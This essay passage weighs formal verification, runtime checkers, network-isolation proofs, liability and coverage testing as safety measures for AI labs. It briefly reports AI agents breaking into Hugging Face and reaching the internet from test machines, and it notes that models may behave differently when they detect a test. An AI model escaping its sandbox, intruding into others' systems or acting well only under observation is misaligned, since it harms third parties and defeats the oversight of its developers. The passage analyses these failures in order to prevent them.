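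The labs had good reason to begin with ordinary measures, because the failures of 2026 involved simpler omissions than Intel's division error. OpenAI had monitors but did not run them on these tests, and Anthropic did not confirm that its supplier had closed the internet connection. Switching on a monitor and checking a connection take much less work than a proof, and might have been enough in these cases.

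## Would a costly failure push AI labs towards proof?

The division error was unusually well suited to proof. A published standard defined the right answer, the divider was a small part of the chip, and researchers had been working on suitable methods for several years. Intel paid for the replacements and could not repair the chips it had sold. It could also prevent the same fault in its next divider by proving that divider correct. A failure at an AI lab could cost more than $475 million and still meet few of these conditions.

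How many it meets depends on what fails. An AI product consists of a trained model, the software that runs the model and limits what it can do, and the chips that both run on.

| Condition | The model's behaviour | The software around it | The chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written standard defines the right answer | Only for narrow properties | Possible for access and isolation rules | Yes, for arithmetic |
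| The unit is small and self-contained | No | Some parts are | Yes, for arithmetic units |
| Methods are nearly ready | Only for small networks | Yes, but they have been expensive | Yes |
| The maker bears the loss | Partly | Partly | Mostly the chip maker, not the lab |
| Repair after release is expensive | Only if others hold copies of the model | Usually not | Yes, unless a patch can avoid the fault |
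| The next product can avoid the same fault | Not reliably | Yes, if engineers rerun the proof | Yes |

The chips come closest to Intel's situation, but correct arithmetic doesn't make a model safe, because a chip that multiplies correctly can still run a model that gives harmful answers.

### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions with simple steps in between. One common step, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the network's parameters, which are the numbers it multiplies by. Because all of this is ordinary calculation, people can prove theorems about it.

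A tiny example network takes an input *x* between −1 and 1, computes *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*), and outputs *a* + *b*. To prove that the output never exceeds 1, a verifier first finds that *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1. This only proves that the output lies between 0 and 2, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is positive or zero, *b* is 0 and the output is at most 1. If *x* is negative, *a* is 0 and the output is also at most 1. In a network with *n* of these max operations, splitting can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so good verifiers use much of their computation to find tighter limits that make splits unnecessary.

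An annual competition measures progress. Eight teams took part in the round that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later there were 13 tools from eleven teams, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These are some of the networks they tried to verify:

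| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter for chatbots | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice obeys ten stated rules |
| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each colour value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changing one or more pixels, up to the whole image, doesn't change the label |

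The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties, found counterexamples to 1,182, and gave one wrong answer. That is a strong result, but most of the image properties concern small changes to one picture, so a proof about one photograph of a road sign doesn't cover a different photograph.

Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, one network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, the verifier could prove that the network would keep the right label under any such change. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labelled 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove that it would keep the right label for 35.5%.

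Verifiers are still far from handling large language models, which are transformers. The competition included vision transformers, but their designers limited them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. These models labelled only about 60% of pictures correctly.

The sentence filter shows a problem with specifications. A chatbot might need to recognise when someone asks whether it is a human. A language model turns the question into a list of numbers, which a small network then classifies. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of each question and drew a box around the resulting numbers. A successful proof covers every point in that box, but a new rewording may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

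The verifiers make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verifiers model networks with exact arithmetic, but real networks round at every step, so whether a borderline counterexample is valid can depend on which software runs the network. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

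#### Bounds for large language models

Researchers have proved weaker results for large language models. A language model produces its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to calculate limits on how likely a response is to pass a given check.

Suppose their program has explored responses with a combined probability of 90%. Those that passed the check account for 60%, and those that failed account for 30%. The chance of passing must then lie between 60% and 70%, because the unexplored 10% could all fail or all pass. If a lab requires at least a 90% chance of passing, the program can already certify the prompt as risky. It explores the most likely continuations first, which narrows the range quickly.

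Wadhwa and colleagues applied this to five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, the largest about 500 times the size of VGGNet-16. They checked for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. Their method certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling. They also drew prompts at random from an adversarial set and concluded, with 95% confidence, that for every model and task at least 42% of the set was risky.

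These results mostly prove danger rather than safety. They also depend on the chosen check, and each calculation covers a single prompt. A model with 50,000 different tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, compared with 10⁴⁸ pairs of inputs for a floating-point instruction. Intel could cover all those pairs because multiplication and division have a simple mathematical structure. Nobody has found a comparable structure in the behaviour of a large language model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) looks for one by matching types of transformer with simpler mathematical machines, though this would at first show what a design can compute, not whether a particular model is safe.

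### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Supporters of proof don't rely on analysing the whole AI model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking the model's actions using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

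Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems to demonstrate safety in advance, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must, because testing can miss dangerous behaviour. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and an AI might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

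One argument for proof in AI rests on a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for understanding what one builds but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers rely on calculations and safety margins and don't prove that a bridge will stand.

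The guarantee can be a limit on probability. Suppose the world model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step. A plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If *ε* is 0.001, this gives 90.5% for 100 steps but 36.8% for 1,000. Long plans therefore need extremely accurate world models or new checks along the way.

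In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI at human level or above. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Finding a proof may be hard, but a simple program can check it with little computation. An untrusted AI could therefore write a program and a proof that the program is safe, and people would need to trust only the checker and the specification.

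They want to build this check into hardware. AI chips would run only programs with a valid proof, and machines that make DNA would fill only orders with a proof of safety. They expect that most of the powerful programs people finally deploy won't be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. Neural networks would help discover methods, which AI would then rewrite as ordinary, provable code.

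Tegmark and Omohundro suggest, as an easy first specification, that nobody should be able to enter a computer without valid credentials. They mention that the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was "00000000" for 15 years. A lock with that code could satisfy their specification, so someone would also have to specify that the code must be hard to guess.

### Where critics and supporters disagree

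Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing tool that about a million programmers use, likes formal methods but objects to these proposals in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). His first objection is that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree, which is why they want to replace the network with ordinary code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, a lab that adopted their plan would lose customers to labs that didn't.

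He also thinks that a world model only shifts the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches the world. Andrew Dickson, another critic, makes a similar point about NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers proved that its landing software was free of certain internal errors, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely on Mars. Harrison drew the same distinction for chips, between the model of a design and the actual system.

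*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach by arguing that a model can be useful without being exact. To show that a machine won't overheat, engineers may need to know only that its temperature stays below 50 degrees. A model that allows every temperature below 50 is vague but safe to rely on, provided the real temperature never reaches 50. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation.

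The disagreement is sharpest over biology. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't know what much of our own genetic material does. Supporters suggest a narrower test, which would check whether any protein that a virus can make could help it enter a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus can't infect people. Supporters admit that this test is beyond present abilities and would also reject some useful gene therapies. It covers only infection, so a DNA sequence that codes for a poison would need a separate specification.

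Bounding what people might do is harder still. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could write a model of human psychology that is guaranteed to cover every possible response, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting that psychology. Supporters concede much of this, and don't consider their approach promising for chatbots because natural language is too open a domain. Dalrymple and colleagues had already acknowledged that "harmful" advice is hard to define, because the effects of advice depend on many facts about the world.

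Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful approximations of this kind are feasible, and added that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if its guarantee were real. The second claim goes too far. A guarantee that depends on assumptions is still worth having, but someone should check those assumptions, as Intel's team did by simulation for its Core i7 proofs.

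Some of the dispute comes from different ideas of what a guarantee is. Dickson believed supporters were promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can allow a small probability of harm. That makes the goal more realistic, but the probability is only as reliable as the world model.

#### A checker that knows when to take over

One design illustrates what supporters could achieve soon. An AI controls a machine, with a simpler controller as backup. Engineers have to prove that the backup can still recover after the AI's next two steps, but not that the AI always acts safely.

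Suppose an AI drives a car at a steady 20 metres a second towards a barrier, and the backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If each step lasts half a second, the car travels 20 metres in two steps. With 100 metres left, the checker lets the AI continue, because the backup would still have 80 metres after two more steps. With 55 metres left, it would have only 35, so the backup must take over now.

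The proof holds only if the brakes, speed and distance are as the engineers assumed, but it requires no knowledge of the network. Supporters think their approach suits electrical grids and supply chains. But an AI lab's main product is a general assistant that writes text and code for millions of people, and most of what it does has no equivalent of a braking distance.

### Proving the software around the model

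A lab has a better chance of proving that the software that keeps a model within its permissions works. OpenAI's rule that breaching one part of a network must not give access to the internet is a good candidate for proof. Suppose a test machine can reach a package server, and the package server can reach the internet. An agent that takes over the server can then reach the internet too. If the server can reach only a gateway, and only the gateway can reach the internet, the agent must take over both. For a network with 50 such parts, a program can check all 50 single breaches and all 1,225 pairs.

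Proof is especially valuable here because a capable agent may search for the one gap, even if people would rarely find it by chance. But the proof depends on an accurate list of connections. In Anthropic's tests, staff thought the internet connection was closed when it was open. A proof based on their understanding of the network would have succeeded, but Claude would still have reached the internet.

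The main obstacle has been cost. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core that had 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about as much work as Intel's Core i7 proofs took, and at the same assumed $232,000 per person-year, it comes to about $530 per line of code.

Kleppmann argues that for most software, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. But in December 2025 he predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream, because it makes proofs cheaper to write and produces so much code that people would rather have a proof than review it all.

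There is good evidence that proofs are becoming easier to produce. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI noted that the share of problems AI systems could prove on miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in about a year. In 2026, AI agents proved a hardware divider correct in eleven hours. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to write Vibecheck, a neural-network verifier, in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for it. But that record comes from tests, and Vibecheck was useful without a proof that it is itself correct.

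There is less evidence about adoption. OpenAI's published response to the intrusion didn't rely on proof, and in the chip industry's 2026 survey the leading uses of AI were in testing and debugging. One lab's response and a survey of hardware engineers aren't enough to settle Kleppmann's prediction, which covers all software and has no deadline beyond "the foreseeable future". He expected habits to become the main obstacle once the technology was ready. The history of chips suggests that writing specifications is another obstacle, as he also recognises. Existing software rarely has a specification as complete as the IEEE standard.

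A costly failure could speed up AI labs' move towards proof if it came from a fault that a short specification would have ruled out, such as a stolen password or an open route out of a test network. If a model gave millions of people subtly bad advice, the lab could lose just as much money without learning what to prove.

### Who would pay for a failure

Intel lost money quickly because its customers wanted replacement chips. An AI lab can harm people who have never bought anything from it, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. These people have no product to return, so they have to persuade the lab to pay or take it to court.

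The law may help them even where no AI statute applies. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not only by what is common. In 1932 a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. This resembles the test for whether a proof pays for itself. A lab that skipped a cheap safeguard could be liable even if every competitor did the same.

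By the same reasoning, voluntary standards can gain legal force. Kierans and colleagues think a court could use the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the American standards agency NIST, to decide what a careful lab would have done. The EU proposed a directive on AI liability that would have addressed the question more directly, but abandoned it in early 2025.

A lab that is liable may still not bear the full loss, because a company can't pay more than it has. American law deals with this problem in nuclear power by capping what the industry owes for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Victims can count on prompt payment up to the cap, but the damage may exceed it. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI labs a similar cap in return for certified safety practices.

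A liability cap can weaken the incentive it is supposed to create. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and removes a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, which makes it worth $1 billion to society. If the lab's liability stops at $1 billion, the safeguard is worth only $10 million to the lab, so the lab would rather take the risk. Requiring the safeguard as a condition of the cap would solve this, provided the certifier knows which safeguards matter.

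Insurance could work in a similar way, because an insurer that expects to pay for a lab's failures has a reason to charge less when the lab reduces the risk. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security which found that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly look at how well an operator manages risk, not only whether it meets the minimum rules. But insurers set prices most easily when they have many past losses to study, and large AI failures are still too few and too varied for that.

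Even a lab that bore all its losses would choose the cheapest effective remedy. If the model runs on the lab's own servers, the lab can withdraw or retrain it, so that remedy will often be repair, as it was for chip makers once they could update microcode. A lab that publishes its model's parameters can't repair the copies on other people's computers, and users can remove any filters around the model. Such a lab is closer to Intel's position in 1994, but it lacks the specification and methods that Intel had for division.

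### The closer parallel: requirements, coverage and tracing

Most chip teams check most of their design by coverage-driven testing rather than proof. Engineers similarly test self-driving cars across combinations of manoeuvre, traffic and weather. AI labs could adopt this method without first finding a way to prove how a large model behaves.

A lab would begin by turning general principles, such as "act safely", into requirements that a test can check, such as "if a task can't be done with the access provided, stop and report this". The lab would then list the circumstances that might affect whether a model complies. With 15 kinds of task, four sources of instructions, five levels of access, and tasks that are either possible or impossible, there are 15 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 600 combinations. If the lab has tested 450 of them, coverage is 75%, and it knows which 150 it hasn't tested.

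This kind of coverage would have been useful before July 2026. Impossible tasks dominated the agents' discussions, so a test plan that combined impossible tasks with a possible route to the internet would have targeted the right conditions. But it would have worked only if someone had thought to list both conditions, a limitation chip testers know well.

The third part of the method is to trace each failure back to the requirement it broke. Aviation already does this under DO-178C, an aircraft software standard that Kierans and colleagues describe as requiring documentation and traceability throughout the software's life. An AI lab could trace a failure to any of several places, each of which calls for a different repair.

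| What the lab finds | What it changes |
|---|---|
| No requirement covered the behaviour | It writes one and adds tests for it |
| A requirement existed, but no test created the situation | It adds that situation and similar ones |
| A test created the situation, but no check noticed the failure | It builds or switches on a monitor |
| A check noticed, but nobody acted | It changes who must respond and when |
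| Everything worked, but the model still broke the rule | It retrains, if necessary from an earlier saved version |

OpenAI's incident involved at least two of these: the monitors that were off and the warning in May that had no effect. Labs already fix problems like these and test again. Tracing would add a record of which requirement failed and which other situations the same weakness might affect, so that a repair covers more than the case that failed.

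This resembles ordinary chip verification more than a proof would, and a costly failure would more easily lead labs to adopt it. Requirements can start incomplete, the first tests are useful immediately, and a court or an insurer can inspect the records. The method can even be used on a model whose inner workings nobody understands.

Testing is also weaker for AI than for chips. A chip tester compares each result with a reference model, while a lab often needs another AI to judge whether an answer was acceptable, and that judge can be wrong. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Even a record with no failures is weaker evidence than it seems. Dalrymple and colleagues infer, for example, that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help probably has a failure rate of less than one per million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million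 miles has a 37% chance of covering a million without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million would take about three million miles without a failure, in conditions that match those the car will meet later.
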